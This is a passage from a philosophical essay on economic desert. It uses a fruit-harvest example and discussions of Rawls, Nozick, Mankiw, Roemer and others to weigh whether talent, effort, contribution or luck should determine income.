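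Replacing desert with responsibility avoids this problem only if the demand for responsibility stops early enough in the chain of causes. One can hold that Cleo must be responsible for working forty hours without holding that she must be responsible for everything that caused her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the more demanding idea the regression principle: if the causes of something are a matter of luck for a person, so is the thing itself. A reckless driver would then be responsible for his recklessness only if he was responsible for its causes, and for their causes, back to a time before his birth. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel found luck in how actions turn out, in the situations people face, in the kind of people they are and in what causes their choices. He wrote that once we subtract all of that, the area free of luck seems to shrink "to an extensionless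 point." David Schmidtz, another philosopher, remarks in *How to Deserve* that the possibility of deserving anything "ended with the big bang" on such a view.

The example of the driver shows that the regress rules out blame as well as reward, which Rawls did not want. As Hurka explains, Scheffler defends Rawls's view that desert may be fundamental to criminal punishment but not to the distribution of income, because only income has to be judged by comparing people. That may be a good reason to treat the two differently, but the regress still applies to punishment, because a burglar's character owes as much to his early life as a surgeon's does.

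Zaitchik, Nozick and Sher treat this result as a refutation, arguing that some people plainly deserve something, so the premise must be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this may be too quick. It cites Nagel's point that the demand for control isn't merely a generalisation from easy cases, since we also find it persuasive in new ones. If a man commits a crime because of severe deprivation in childhood, many people think him less responsible, and his lack of control over the causes seems to be the reason. Anyone who rejects the regression principle has to explain that judgement another way.

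John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza suggest that responsible people must have gone through a process of taking responsibility. Susan Hurley suggests that they must have acquired their habits of thought in a way that left them able to respond well enough to good reasons. Either account might excuse some victims of deprivation without excusing everyone, and Ana is presumably responsible for her twenty hours of picking under both. A reader who still finds the regress convincing can accept that nobody deserves anything, but this applies to effort as much as to talent, so Cleo's long hours are no better a basis for reward than Ana's gift.

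Nozick replies that the foundations of desert need not be "deserved, all the way down." An author can earn praise for writing *A Theory of Justice*, he suggests, without having earned the abilities that went into it. People simply have some of the things they use, and they wrong nobody by having them. He adds that "arbitrary" is ambiguous. There may be no moral reason why Ana has a talent rather than Ben, but her having it may still make a moral difference. Similarly, there was no moral reason for one particular sperm to reach the egg, yet the person who resulted matters morally. Schmidtz argues in *How to Deserve* that luck doesn't make anyone deserving, but that without further argument we can say only that it is morally neutral.

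Nozick tries to defend people's claim to their earnings without appealing to desert. He argues that people are entitled to their talents and to whatever they gain from them by legitimate means, so they are entitled to what they earn. Rawls agrees that people have a right to their natural abilities and to what they earn under fair rules. But he and Nozick disagree about which rules are fair, and a person's right to their own abilities doesn't settle that disagreement.

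### Desert without responsibility

This leaves the more modest premise that people must be responsible for the feature that makes them deserving, whatever caused it. The American philosopher Fred Feldman rejects even this. He argues that people can deserve something because of events they aren't responsible for, as when restaurant customers deserve compensation after eating spoiled food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the examples of a person who deserves an apology for a gross insult and a sick child who deserves his parents' care and sympathy.

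Desert theorists often reply that compensation is a separate kind of desert. Napoletano (2023), in *Can Essentiality of Origin Save Meritocracy From The Luck Objection?*, cites the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti on this point. The distinction is real, though it may look like a way of saving a rule by setting aside the cases that break it. Compensation brings the customers back towards where they would have been without the bad food, whereas a reward gives someone credit, and it is natural to ask how much of the credit is theirs. So Feldman's cases show that desert doesn't by definition require responsibility, but not that Ana can deserve a reward for something she isn't responsible for.

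Counterexamples involving rewards would be better, and the economist Bryan Caplan offers some in Bet On It's *Defending Desert*. He criticises Olsaretti for relying on the premise that nobody deserves to profit from inborn talent. He thinks this premise implies that smart students don't deserve better grades, great athletes don't deserve to win, and inventors don't deserve to get rich from their ideas. The student and the athlete are persuasive examples. A grade is meant to measure how good an essay is, and a race is meant to determine who is fastest, so adjusting either for talent would defeat its purpose. The inventor example assumes an answer to the question in dispute, and income isn't meant to measure anything. Caplan's view is unusual even among libertarians. He writes that at a conference on Olsaretti's book, he was the only one of more than a dozen participants willing to defend the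 free market on grounds of desert.

In the doctoral thesis *Desert* (2022), Steven Wu argues that unearned talent matters mainly when people compete for something scarce. Suppose Sally was born able to wiggle her ears and has developed an amusing act around it. Both she and her friend Suzie, who plays the fiddle, deserve applause for their performances. But if they compete for £100 by reciting three pages of a dictionary from memory, and Suzie has a photographic memory, Sally can complain of an unfair advantage, because Suzie's gift keeps Sally from winning the prize.

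The harvest fits neither example exactly. Once the fruit is in, every basket Ana takes is one that Ben can't have. But she picked 200 more baskets than she would have at ordinary speed, so she could keep those 200 and leave the others with as much as if she had no special talent. Her talent therefore need not leave Ben worse off, unlike the talent of an applicant who beats him to a job.

### The difference between Ana and Ben

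Rawls's argument is more convincing when applied to comparisons between people. One can accept that Ana deserves something for twenty hours of picking but deny that she deserves more than Ben, because they worked equally long and only her gift explains the difference in their contributions. More generally, if the whole difference between two people's contributions comes from things neither is responsible for, it doesn't make one more deserving than the other. This principle doesn't lead to the regress because it concerns only differences between people, so it doesn't require Ana to deserve her hands, which Ben has too.

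Napoletano similarly argues that Daisy, the Yale applicant with the expensive schooling, is responsible for some of her merit, but not for the extra merit that her upbringing gives her over an equally talented and hard-working rival. The same reasoning seems to apply to Ana's extra 200 baskets.

If the growers accept this and ignore Ana's and Dev's extra speed, the four contributions count as 200, 200, 400 and 200 baskets. Dividing the harvest in those proportions gives Cleo 560 baskets and each of the others 280, the same as the luck egalitarian division by hours. In this case, a desertist who accepts the comparative argument ends up rewarding people for how long they work instead of what they produce.

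Ana could object that she chose to use her gift when she could have rested, and that Ben did not help pick the extra baskets. That is true, but Ben also used the ability he had for twenty hours, and her hours were no harder than his. Whether she still has the better claim depends on whether people earn rewards by trying or by producing.

### Sher on the ability to try

The comparative argument leaves Cleo's claim intact only if her longer hours aren't also due to luck. If her upbringing gave her far more capacity for effort than Ben has, the difference in their hours may be as unearned as Ana's speed. This is why Rawls's remark about character matters so much to his argument.

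Sher replies that people needn't deserve an ability that others have too. Cleo's claim would be in doubt if she were much more able to make an effort than Ben, but her greater effort doesn't show that she was. Ben may have had the same ability and not used it. Wu, whose discussion draws on Sher, adds that people can often take steps to make up for a weakness, so someone who is easily distracted may still be able to concentrate for longer.

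Wu also suggests telling unused ability from impaired ability by asking whether the person had a reason to hold back. A pupil who does badly in English because she wants to spend her energy on maths has chosen to make less effort. If another pupil is dyslexic and does badly in English even though she loves it and hopes to study it at college, her dyslexia has probably held her back. The test gives sensible results for these two pupils, but it is too generous to others. People often put off work when they have no reason to, and they would all count as impaired on Wu's test, though some are just idle.

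Sher's reply also gives Cleo less support than she might want, because Ben may have been able to stay for forty hours and still have found it much harder than she did. Every hour is equally hard in the harvest example by assumption, but how much the difficulty of the same work varies between real people is an empirical question.

Similar reasoning covers some differences in talent, because people can sometimes make up for a lack of talent with extra work. Cleo has no gift for picking, yet she picked as many baskets as Ana, and Ben could have done the same. But he would have needed forty hours to pick what Ana picked in twenty. They had an equal opportunity to reach 400 baskets only if we ignore how much work each of them would have needed to do. If Ana had picked 100 baskets an hour, Ben could hardly have caught up.

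### Mulligan on inborn traits

Mulligan denies that Ana's gift is luck. He relies on the American philosopher Saul Kripke's thesis that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg. Mulligan adds that our genes determine our inborn talents, so we could not have lacked them, and that what could not have been otherwise is not a matter of luck. On this view, Ana may be lucky to exist, but given that she exists, she isn't lucky to be gifted. The argument doesn't apply to Dev's training, because he would have been the same person without it.

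Napoletano grants all this for the sake of argument and replies that Ana's gift might still have been worthless. Demand for chess rose sharply after the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, and strong players could earn more by playing online, although they were no more talented than before. People also don't control how many others share their talent. On Mulligan's view, the second-best musician might deserve more if the best one had never existed. Mulligan's theory excludes some of this luck, since he thinks people don't deserve income that merely reflects the scarcity of their skill. But he can't exclude luck in demand, because how much people contribute depends on what others want.

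This also weakens the contrast between Ana and Dev, since each benefits from a fact that neither controlled and that could have been different. On Kripke's thesis, Dev could not have had different biological parents, but his parents could have been poor. Ana could not have had different genes, but she could have lived where nobody needed fruit pickers.

Napoletano's deeper objection is that Ana isn't responsible for her gift even if she could not have lacked it. He thinks luck matters to desert because people aren't responsible for what is purely luck, so showing that a talent isn't luck does little to support desert if nobody is responsible for the talent either. Responsibility also explains why a person who commits a crime during a hallucination deserves less punishment. Mulligan's argument also implies that someone who goes blind because of their genes hasn't had bad luck, since they could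 not have had other genes, but almost everyone would say that they have.

Mulligan has also argued that it is "not just false but unintelligible" to say that people don't deserve their talents or character, because these traits make them who they are. Napoletano answers that impossible claims can be intelligible. We understand "two plus two equals five," which is how we know that it is false. And if nobody could deserve their talents, then it is true that nobody does.

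Napoletano overstates his case when he says that our claims to reward are weaker because our merits depend causally on inborn talents. Everything anyone does depends causally on some inborn feature, so his claim threatens to bring back the regress. His objection works better if he confines it to differences between people, as he does with Daisy.

### Which kinds of luck cancel desert

Luck can affect how people's actions turn out, how they grow up and what they are born with. Miller and Mulligan agree that much of the luck in outcomes doesn't change what people deserve. Miller calls it integral luck, and Napoletano gives the example of a foolish investment that pays off because of unforeseen events. If the wind blows ripe fruit into Ben's baskets while he sleeps, he doesn't deserve that fruit for his picking. Wu describes two firefighters who save ten and twenty people from different burning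 buildings. If the first saved fewer only because fewer were inside, the two may be equally deserving. This view is easy to defend because the luck lies outside anything the person did.

Miller is more tolerant of luck in people's abilities. According to Napoletano, he holds that the best candidate deserves the job even if luck made them the best. If the growers apply the same reasoning to the harvest, Ana deserves credit for all 400 of her baskets, and it is hard to deny that Dev deserves credit for all of his. They can still object that Ben never had Dev's opportunities, but that objection concerns the opportunities rather than what Dev deserves for his picking.

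Mulligan holds that luck in upbringing can weaken desert but that luck in inborn talent does not. His comparison of unequal opportunity to a head start in a race doesn't fully support this. A runner with a head start covers less ground than the others, so winning doesn't show that he is the fastest. Dev, however, did pick 400 baskets. He is more like a runner whose parents paid for a good coach, and many people would say that such a runner deserves to win. If he doesn't deserve to win because the others had no coach, it is hard to explain why a runner who wins because he was born with longer legs does.

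Olsaretti thinks luck undermines more claims of desert. Napoletano reports her argument that desert matters to distributive justice only if it is sensitive to equality of opportunity, and according to Bet On It, she also denies that people deserve to profit from inborn talent. If people can deserve unequal shares only when they had a fair chance to be equally deserving, Cleo may deserve more than Ben, but Ana and Dev do not.

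Miller's and Olsaretti's positions are both easier to defend than Mulligan's, because they can treat Ana and Dev alike. The choice between them depends on the purpose of a desert claim. If the purpose is only to credit Ana for what she did, her gift is no more of a problem than her hands are. But if it is to explain to Ben why she should have twice as much as he does for the same hours, an advantage that neither of them is responsible for is a poor explanation. The growers are dividing one harvest and owe each other such an explanation, so Olsaretti's position seems better for their case. A desertist who accepts it can still say that Ana deserves a share for her work, but not that she deserves exactly what she picked.

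## What earns the reward: effort, skill or contribution

Ana and Cleo each picked 400 baskets, Ana in 20 hours and Cleo in 40. They deserve the same income if people deserve it for what they produce, but Cleo deserves twice as much if people deserve it for effort. A third view is that people deserve pay for the burdens of their work, such as danger or long training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on distributive justice sorts most modern theories of economic desert into these three groups. Miller bases desert on contribution, Wojciech Sadurski on effort, and James Dick and Julian Lamont on burdens.

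The table shows the 1,400 baskets divided on each basis, and also by skill, measured by picking speed. For burdens, each grower gets five baskets per hour of picking, assumed to be just enough to make up for the work, and the growers share the rest equally.

| Basis | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 400 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Effort | 280 | 280 | 560 | 280 |
| Skill | 467 | 233 | 233 | 467 |
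| Burdens | 325 | 325 | 425 | 325 |

### Trying, being good at it, and producing something

Effort is an attractive basis for reward because people have more control over how long they work than over their natural speed at picking fruit, though circumstances may shape effort too. But effort can be useless, as in Hurka's example of someone who works hard at counting blades of grass. If effort alone made people deserving, the growers would owe him some of their fruit.

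An effort theorist can answer that only effort aimed at producing something people want should count. That excludes the grass counter, but it includes a fifth grower who picks for 20 hours in a corner of the orchard where all the fruit is rotten inside, which nobody could have known. At equal hourly pay, she would get 233 of the baskets the others picked. Many people would think she deserves something, since she did everything Ben did and had worse luck. They would probably be less generous if she had picked good fruit with one hand for fun and taken twice as long. So we need an idea of sensible effort, and it is hard to explain what makes effort sensible without mentioning what it is likely to produce.

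Skill is a worse basis for income. If shares depended on picking speed, Cleo would get no more than Ben despite her extra 20 hours of work, and a gifted picker who did no work that week would have as good a claim as Ana. Skill matters in hiring because an employer has to choose before seeing the work, but after the harvest the growers can look at what each person did. A reward for the years spent acquiring a skill is better understood as a reward for effort or burdens.

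Hurka's own theory multiplies effort by contribution. If we simply added them, the grass counter would deserve something for his effort, and a person whose skin painlessly gave off a pleasant scent would deserve something for the pleasure it gave others. Multiplying gives both nothing. It also makes rewards proportional. Suppose a worker deserves $10 an hour for contribution and $10 for effort, and then doubles her contribution. Adding raises her pay from $20 to $30, while multiplying doubles it.

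Hurka applies the theory to each hour of work. Ana picks twice as much as Cleo in an equally hard hour, so she deserves twice as much for it, but Cleo works twice as many hours. They end up with 400 baskets each, just as they would if only contribution mattered. The theory gives a different answer from contribution alone when some people dislike their work more than others, because Hurka counts as effort everything about a job that goes against the worker's preferences. If Ana came to love every minute of picking, she would deserve nothing for her 400 baskets. That is hard to accept and conflicts with Miller's observation that we don't think people should earn less because they love their jobs.

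### Paying people for what their work costs them

When the growers pay for burdens, Cleo gets 100 baskets more than anyone else, but these only make up for her 20 extra hours. Subtracting five baskets for each hour of work leaves every grower 225 baskets better off, so the unequal pay gives all four the same net benefit.

Compensation alone gives nobody a claim to the remaining 900 baskets, so sharing them equally is an addition to the theory. Hurka's main objection is that if people deserve only compensation, ideal pay would leave them no better off than if they had not worked. If an hour of picking were so unpleasant that it took 14 baskets to make up for it, compensation would use up the whole harvest and the growers would gain nothing by working. Hurka adds that most people think doctors should earn more because of their long training, but don't insist on limiting the extra pay to the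 cost of that training.

A defender of compensation can reasonably reply that pay above this level may be useful as an incentive without being deserved. But desert then accounts for only part of what people earn. On this view, desert can explain why a diver should earn more than someone who does similar work on land, but not why a surgeon should gain from saving more lives.

Contribution explains why other people should pay Ana, since customers benefit from the fruit she picks, not from how tired she is. But it rewards her natural talent as well as her work, so useful effort seems the better basis for comparing the growers with each other. Nobody can observe how hard millions of people are trying, though, and most desertists who write about income have chosen contribution.

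### Four measures of contribution

The growers' contributions are easy to measure because no grower affects how much the others pick. In most jobs, it is harder to separate one person's work from another's, and buyers place different values on what they make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meritocracy discusses several possible measures of contribution.

One measure of contribution is willingness to pay, the highest price buyers would give for what someone produces. Another is consumer surplus, the difference between that price and what they actually pay. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £5,000 for a diamond ring and gets it for £4,990. On a hot day, the same buyer would pay up to £20 for a jug of water and gets it for £1. The jeweller contributes far more by willingness to pay, but the water seller contributes more by consumer surplus, £19 against £10.

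Both measures have problems. Rich people can pay more for the same pleasure, so if willingness to pay measures contribution, someone who serves the rich contributes more than someone who serves the poor equally well. Consumer surplus depends on the price, which makes it an odd guide to what the seller should get. If the water seller raised her price to £19 because she had contributed £19, her contribution by this measure would fall to £1.

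Economists more often use marginal product, the difference a person makes to total output when everything else stays the same. Suppose Fay can make 10 chairs a month alone and Gus can make 20, but together they make 50. Without Fay, output would fall from 50 to 20, so her marginal product is 30. Without Gus, it would fall to 10, so his is 40. These add up to 70 chairs, but there are only 50 to share. Marginal products add up to total output only under constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output.

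One response is to keep the ratio and scale the shares down, which gives Fay about 21 chairs and Gus about 29. Another is to give each person their Shapley value, which is the average amount they add when they join the group, taken over every possible order of joining. If Fay joins first, she adds 10 chairs and Gus adds 40. If Gus joins first, he adds 20 and Fay adds 30. Fay's average is 20 and Gus's is 30, which add up to 50.

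| | Output alone | Marginal product | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Gus | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 50 |

However, we can treat Shapley values as measures of desert only if we already think it fair to split a joint gain equally. Fay and Gus make 20 more chairs together than they would apart, and the Shapley value gives each of them half of that gain on top of what they could have made alone. Gus might argue that he should get twice as much of the gain as Fay because he is twice as productive alone. We can't settle this by asking who made the extra chairs, since neither could have made them without the other.

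Capital raises a similar problem. The entry on meritocracy describes a worker who makes 100 widgets a day in someone else's factory. Neither the worker nor the factory could produce anything alone, so each has a marginal product of 100 and a Shapley value of 50. Now suppose an equally good worker becomes available and the factory needs only one of them. The original worker does the same work as before, but his marginal product drops to zero because output would no longer fall if he left. His Shapley value drops to about 17, because he adds 100 widgets only if he joins after the factory and before the other worker, which happens in one of six possible orders.

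Whether this is a mistake depends on what we mean by a person's contribution. Hurka compares what happens when someone works with what would happen if they didn't and other workers adjusted. LPE Project's *You Didn't Earn That* defines a worker's product by assuming that nobody replaces them. These definitions give very different results for a hospital porter whose job could be filled quickly. He contributes almost nothing if we assume that someone would replace him, but much more if we assume that nobody would, because some patients then wouldn't reach the operating theatre.

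### Mankiw's defence of market pay

Mankiw (2010), in *Spreading the Wealth Around*, argues that people who contribute more deserve higher incomes, whether or not they need the money as an incentive. In standard economic theory, workers in a perfectly competitive market earn the value of their marginal product. A firm gains by hiring until one more worker would add no more than the wage, and competition for workers stops it from paying less than they add. Mankiw concludes that under these ideal conditions, everyone gets their just deserts.

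Mankiw recognises that real markets differ from this ideal. A factory owner who pollutes a river gets more than he contributes, so Mankiw would tax the pollution. A scientist gets less than he contributes when his discoveries help people who never pay for them, so Mankiw would subsidise basic research. He also thinks that the rich should pay more for courts and police because they have more property to protect. His theory allows for programmes to help the poor, since most people want less poverty but would prefer someone else to pay for it.

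Mankiw believes that with these corrections, most large incomes are roughly deserved. He thinks few people resent J. K. Rowling's millions, though many resent an executive who fills the board with friends. In *Defending the One Percent*, Mankiw (2013) argues that if friendly boards explained executives' high pay, companies with a controlling owner should pay less. But he cites research in which pay had grown faster at closely held companies than at public ones, and chief executives tended to get more when a public company went private. This is good evidence that friendly boards are not the whole explanation, though owners may have to pay the going rate whatever an executive contributes.

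He also argues from people's freedom to leave. If a group could do better by trading only among themselves, they would leave, and in a large enough economy only competitive market outcomes would give no group a reason to do so. With only a few people, a wider range of outcomes would keep everyone together. If Fay would leave if she got fewer than 10 of their 50 chairs, and Gus would leave if he got fewer than 20, they would stay together under any division that gave Fay between 10 and 30 chairs and Gus the rest. The argument also assumes that people are entitled to take their talents and property with them when they leave, so it isn't really about desert.

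### Bargaining, rivals and tastes

How Fay and Gus divide the chairs will probably depend on how well each can bargain. If Fay needs money this week and Gus doesn't, he may get 38 of the 50 chairs, even though neither has worked any differently. *Just Deserts?*, an essay by the economist Nancy Folbre, disputes Mankiw's theory partly because earnings reflect bargaining power as well as productivity. In *Evening Must-Read*, the economist Robert Solow objects that Mankiw writes as if the richest 1 percent were mainly innovators whose products are worth far more to buyers than they cost. Solow thinks people would worry less about high incomes if that were true.

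Even if everyone earned their marginal product, that might not show their pay was just. Bruenig (2013), in *A circularity in Just Deserts*, imagines that universities are no longer allowed to select their students. Some people who would have become accountants become architects instead, and their marginal products change. Employers still pay people what they add to output, so both systems pass Mankiw's test, and we can't use it to decide which is fairer. Mankiw could reply that the test was only meant to judge pay within a given system, but then he can't use it to defend that system against someone who wants to change the rules.

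Hurka finds a more basic circularity in the claim that the market pays people what they contribute. If a masseur's product is whatever clients pay him, the claim means only that the market pays him what it pays him. Hurka avoids this by measuring contribution by how well people's work satisfies the preferences of others, regardless of what those others pay. But we would then need to compare how much satisfaction different people get, and Mankiw himself complains that utilitarians have no way to do this.

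Baumann (2014), in *Defending the One Percent?*, raises similar doubts about measurement and asks whether a nurse contributes only about a twentieth as much as a typical member of the top 1 percent. In 2009, registered nurses in the United States earned $66,530 on average, while the average income in the top 1 percent was $1,219,700. Mankiw could answer that marginal product is the difference one worker makes. Hospitals would close without nurses, but losing one nurse among many matters much less. This may explain part of the gap, but it does little to justify it. If half of all nurses resigned, the marginal product of those who stayed would rise, and it is hard to see why they would have become more deserving.

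Pay also depends on buyers' tastes. Mulligan, in *What's Wrong with Libertarianism*, reports that Justin Bieber made $80 million a year, roughly 150 times as much as the concertmaster of the New York Philharmonic. Mulligan thinks the comparison should give us pause, and adds that markets help to create the tastes they satisfy. But if contribution means giving people what they want, Bieber contributed a great deal. To say that he earned too much, Mulligan needs another standard of good music. He believes there is one, but doesn't think the state can identify it. Mulligan's book on meritocracy doesn't explain how a market would come to reward the better work, according to one review.

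### Economic rent

Some income doesn't reflect the recipient's contribution at all. Economic rent, in the older sense, is payment for something that nature provides free. The entry on meritocracy gives the example of a man who controls a wild orchard and charges people to pick there. The trees bear the same fruit whether or not anyone pays him, so taxing the charge would not reduce the harvest. In the case where Dev inherits the orchard, his 500 baskets are rent of this kind.

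Modern economists often define rent more broadly, as income above what someone could get from their next best option. If Ana could get only 200 baskets elsewhere, half of her 400 are rent in this broad sense, even though she picked all of them. A desertist who rewards contribution has no reason to object to that half. So on this view, high earners can deserve more than they would need to stay in their jobs. Mulligan objects that many of them receive more than they produce. He cites an estimate by the economist Dean Baker that rents from patents and copyright, finance, executive pay and protected professions come to between 6.2 and 8.5 percent of GDP.

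### Pay for luck and looks

In 2001, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied whether chief executives earn more when their companies do well through luck. Mulligan reports that they found luck affected pay as much as performance did. One explanation is that executives can influence the people who set their pay. Another is that lucky executives also get better offers elsewhere, so their companies must pay more to keep them.

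Some later researchers found that executives' pay rises more with good luck than it falls with bad luck, which looked like a sign of rent. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tested this on chief executives between 1992 and 2014, whose pay averaged about $4.3 million. They used the returns of the stock market and of each company's industry to estimate how much of the company's performance was luck, and treated the rest as skill.

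Such a test involves at least 17 choices about method, so they tried more than 200 versions. They concluded that the asymmetry does not exist. When they varied their basic set-up, fewer than 3 percent of the estimates showed a statistically significant asymmetry of the expected kind. They could reproduce the earlier result, but it disappeared after small changes to the method and did not hold in data from 2002 to 2014.

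This is strong evidence against one suspected form of rent, though Daniel and colleagues add that executives may still extract rent in other ways. Symmetry also doesn't make pay for luck deserved. If an oil executive's pay rises and falls with the price of oil, some of it depends on something the executive didn't do. The gains and losses might balance over a long career, but not for someone who happens to run the company only during a boom.

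Appearance affects pay as well. Mulligan cites research by Daniel Hamermesh and Jeff Biddle in which homely men earned 9 percent less an hour than men of average looks, and handsome men 5 percent more, other things equal. Mulligan regards the premium as rent because appearance doesn't affect how well people do most jobs. That seems right for surgeons, but it is less clear for sales staff. If customers buy more from good-looking people, a desertist who measures contribution by what buyers will pay has to count looks. To exclude them, the desertist must explain why customers' tastes should count when they choose a song but not when they choose whom to buy it from.

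### Wages as prices

A more general objection is that because wages are prices, they can't reflect what people deserve. If a town has too few plumbers, their wages rise until more people train as plumbers or move there, and then fall again. The plumbers already there earn more for a while without working harder or better. Hayek thought it a good thing that pay can differ from merit in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on distributive justice similarly distinguishes incentives, which are meant to influence what people will do, from desert, which depends on what they have done.

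A desertist can reply that a wage may be both a price that serves as an incentive and close to what the worker deserves. Hurka thinks markets roughly reward the right things, because employers offer more to people who contribute more and workers demand more for strenuous jobs or long training. He regards this as only a partial defence, since employers pay for the contribution they perceive, which may differ from the real one, but it is enough to support the desertist's reply.

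The plumbers are a harder case because, by marginal product, they do contribute more during the shortage, when the town would miss each of them more. A desertist who accepts that measure can say they deserve the higher wage. One who thinks desert depends on what the plumbers themselves do must regard the increase as undeserved, and might want to tax it away. But plumbers elsewhere decide whether to move based on the pay they would keep, so few would come if the tax took the whole increase. The town may therefore have to let its plumbers keep money that, on this view, they don't deserve.

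## Whether effort can be separated from circumstance

Useful effort seemed the best basis for comparing the growers, largely because people have more control over how long they work than over how fast they pick. But how long they work can depend on their talent. Suppose Ana and Ben have each picked for twenty hours and may stay for another twenty. Each is willing to stay only if an extra hour brings at least 11 baskets. If they keep what they pick, an extra hour brings Ana 20 baskets and Ben 10, so she stays and he goes home. She ends up with 800 baskets and he ends up with 200.

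Ana's talent made each hour more productive and also gave her a reason to work more hours. She worked twice as long as Ben, but they followed the same rule, and he would have stayed too if he had been as fast as she is. The difference in their hours therefore doesn't by itself show that she deserves more.

If Ana and Ben pool the fruit they pick and divide it by hours worked, each gets 15 baskets an hour. Both then stay, and each takes home 600, provided that Ana doesn't slow down. Equal hourly pay therefore removes one way talent affects effort. But it doesn't remove the influence of upbringing, which Rawls had in mind when he doubted that people can take credit for the character behind their efforts. If Cleo's parents taught her to finish whatever she started and Ben's parents didn't teach him that, she may work longer than he does at any rate of pay.

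### Rewarding effort that depends on talent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on justice and luck describes four people who have 80 units of reward to share. It assumes that talent is a matter of luck and effort is not. Claude would work hard and Dorothy would not, whatever their talents. Adam and Beatrice would work hard only if they were talented. The last column below gives each person the average of what they would get for their effort with high talent and with low talent.

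| Person | Talent | Effort | Effort with the opposite talent | Reward for actual effort | Reward for average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Low | Low | High | 17.5 | 20 |
| Beatrice | High | High | Low | 22.5 | 20 |
| Claude | Low | High | High | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Dorothy | High | Low | Low | 17.5 | 17.5 |

If rewards depend only on actual effort, Adam can complain that he and Beatrice differ only in talent. She would have been as idle as he is if she had been born without hers. Rewarding the average effort a person would make with and without talent answers his complaint, but then Beatrice gets less than Claude for working just as hard, because she would have worked less without her talent.

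Beatrice's complaint seems stronger. Hardly anyone knows how hard they would have worked with different talents, and it would be strange for their income to depend on it. But Adam has a point, because he had less reason to work than she did. It may be better to give people similar reasons to work and then reward what they actually do, as Ana and Ben did when they pooled their fruit.

### Roemer's types and ranks

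Roemer, the economist whose method Arneson's theory seemed to need, compares people with others who share their circumstances, which avoids asking what particular people would have done with other talents or parents. In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer (2002) first chooses an outcome, such as income, and lists the circumstances that affect it. He groups people with the same circumstances into a type and ranks the people in each type by effort. He counts two people from different types as having tried equally hard if they have the same rank within their types.

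Suppose the median pupil from a poor family studies 10 hours a week and the median pupil from a rich family studies 20. A poor pupil who studies 15 hours may study more than 80 percent of poor pupils do, while a rich pupil who studies 20 hours studies more than only half of rich pupils do. Roemer's measure compares pupils with others from the same background, so it counts the poor pupil as having tried harder despite studying five hours less.

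Roemer's reason is that the gap between the medians is a fact about the types rather than about any one pupil. When thousands of poor pupils study half as much as thousands of rich ones, it is hard to believe that they all happened to choose differently. The poor pupils may have no quiet room, or a job after school, or no relatives who gained anything from studying. Roemer later adds, in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (2024), that the comparison makes sense only if we have a causal explanation of why one group found it harder to study.

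He then uses the ranks to choose between policies. For each rank, he looks at the type that does worst at that rank, and he chooses the policy that makes the average of these worst results as high as possible. If v(t, p, φ) is the outcome under policy φ for someone of type t at rank p, the policy should maximise

∫₀¹ minₜ v(t, p, φ) dp.

In the invented example below, each type has equal numbers of pupils at three levels of effort, and the figures are their later hourly wages after tax.

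| Policy | Poor pupils: low, middle, high effort | Rich pupils: low, middle, high effort | Average wage | Average of the lower wage at each rank | Lowest wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal school spending | £8, £10, £14 | £12, £18, £24 | £14.33 | £10.67 | £8 |
| Extra spending on poor pupils | £10, £13, £17 | £11, £15, £19 | £14.17 | £13.33 | £10 |
| Steep tax on high wages | £11, £12, £13 | £11, £12, £13 | £12.00 | £12.00 | £11 |

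Someone who wants the highest average wage will choose equal spending, and someone who cares only about the lowest wage will choose the steep tax. Roemer's rule favours extra spending on poor pupils. This leaves a £7 wage gap between the hardest-working and least hard-working poor pupils, which Roemer doesn't regard as unfair.

Because such a policy applies to whole groups, no official has to decide how hard a particular person tried. This is part of Roemer's answer to Anderson, who objects that judging people's responsibility is intrusive and demeaning. A health ministry could study a small sample of patients to learn how poverty and habits affect two diseases, and set one standard of treatment for each disease. Doctors would not need to ask patients whether they smoked before treating them. Under the same approach, Ben would not have to prove that he can't pick faster.

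Ranks are a less satisfactory measure of how hard somebody tried. If every poor pupil studies five more hours, their ranks stay the same, so none of them gets credit for the extra work under Roemer's measure. A pupil's rank can also fall just because others of the same type work harder. The method also needs large groups. Cleo outranks Ben, who picks at the same speed and also had no training, but Ana is the only grower with her gift, so there is nobody to rank her against.

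### What belongs on the list of circumstances

The result depends heavily on which factors count as circumstances. Roemer includes anything beyond a person's control and anything else society doesn't want to hold people responsible for, so the list is partly a political choice. In one of his examples, the only circumstance is parents' social and economic status. Everything else that affects wages, including inborn talent, then counts as effort. Roemer calls this a "politically conservative" assumption because it credits people with more than they are responsible for.

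Mulligan and Olsaretti could both use Roemer's method and disagree about whether to list inborn talent as a circumstance. Each could use it to work out what their view would require, but they couldn't use it to determine which of them is right about talent, or where circumstance ends and effort begins.

A longer list of circumstances also leaves less inequality to attribute to effort. Roemer gives an example with five: sex, race, a rural or urban childhood, four levels of parental income and four levels of IQ. If race has two categories, these make 128 combinations, or types, so a population of about a million has roughly 8,000 people in each. Ten more yes-or-no circumstances would reduce the average to eight people, and another three would reduce it to one. If each person is the only member of their type, all inequality is between types, and the method attributes none of it to effort.

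Roemer thinks people aren't responsible for what they do before an age of consent, which might be 16, so he counts everything they did or that happened to them before then as circumstance. Because every childhood is different, no two people have exactly the same circumstances. He accepts that this view has radical implications for redistribution among adults, but he would rather give children better schooling and care than lower the age of responsibility.

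Roemer's position is easier to accept for a child of six than for one of fifteen. Many fifteen-year-olds can see why they should revise for an exam, and some do it while their equally fortunate friends don't. Roemer says that responsibility might increase gradually and that he uses a single age for simplicity. A gradual increase seems right, but it means even a complete biography would contain some choices for which the person deserves partial credit.

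### Effort that is caused but still one's own

One way to stop the list of circumstances from growing without limit is to deny that every cause of effort is an excuse. Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes made those actions inevitable. Roemer, a compatibilist, generally holds people responsible for what they do after calm, conscious thought, though he recognises that science may eventually explain those actions by circumstances.

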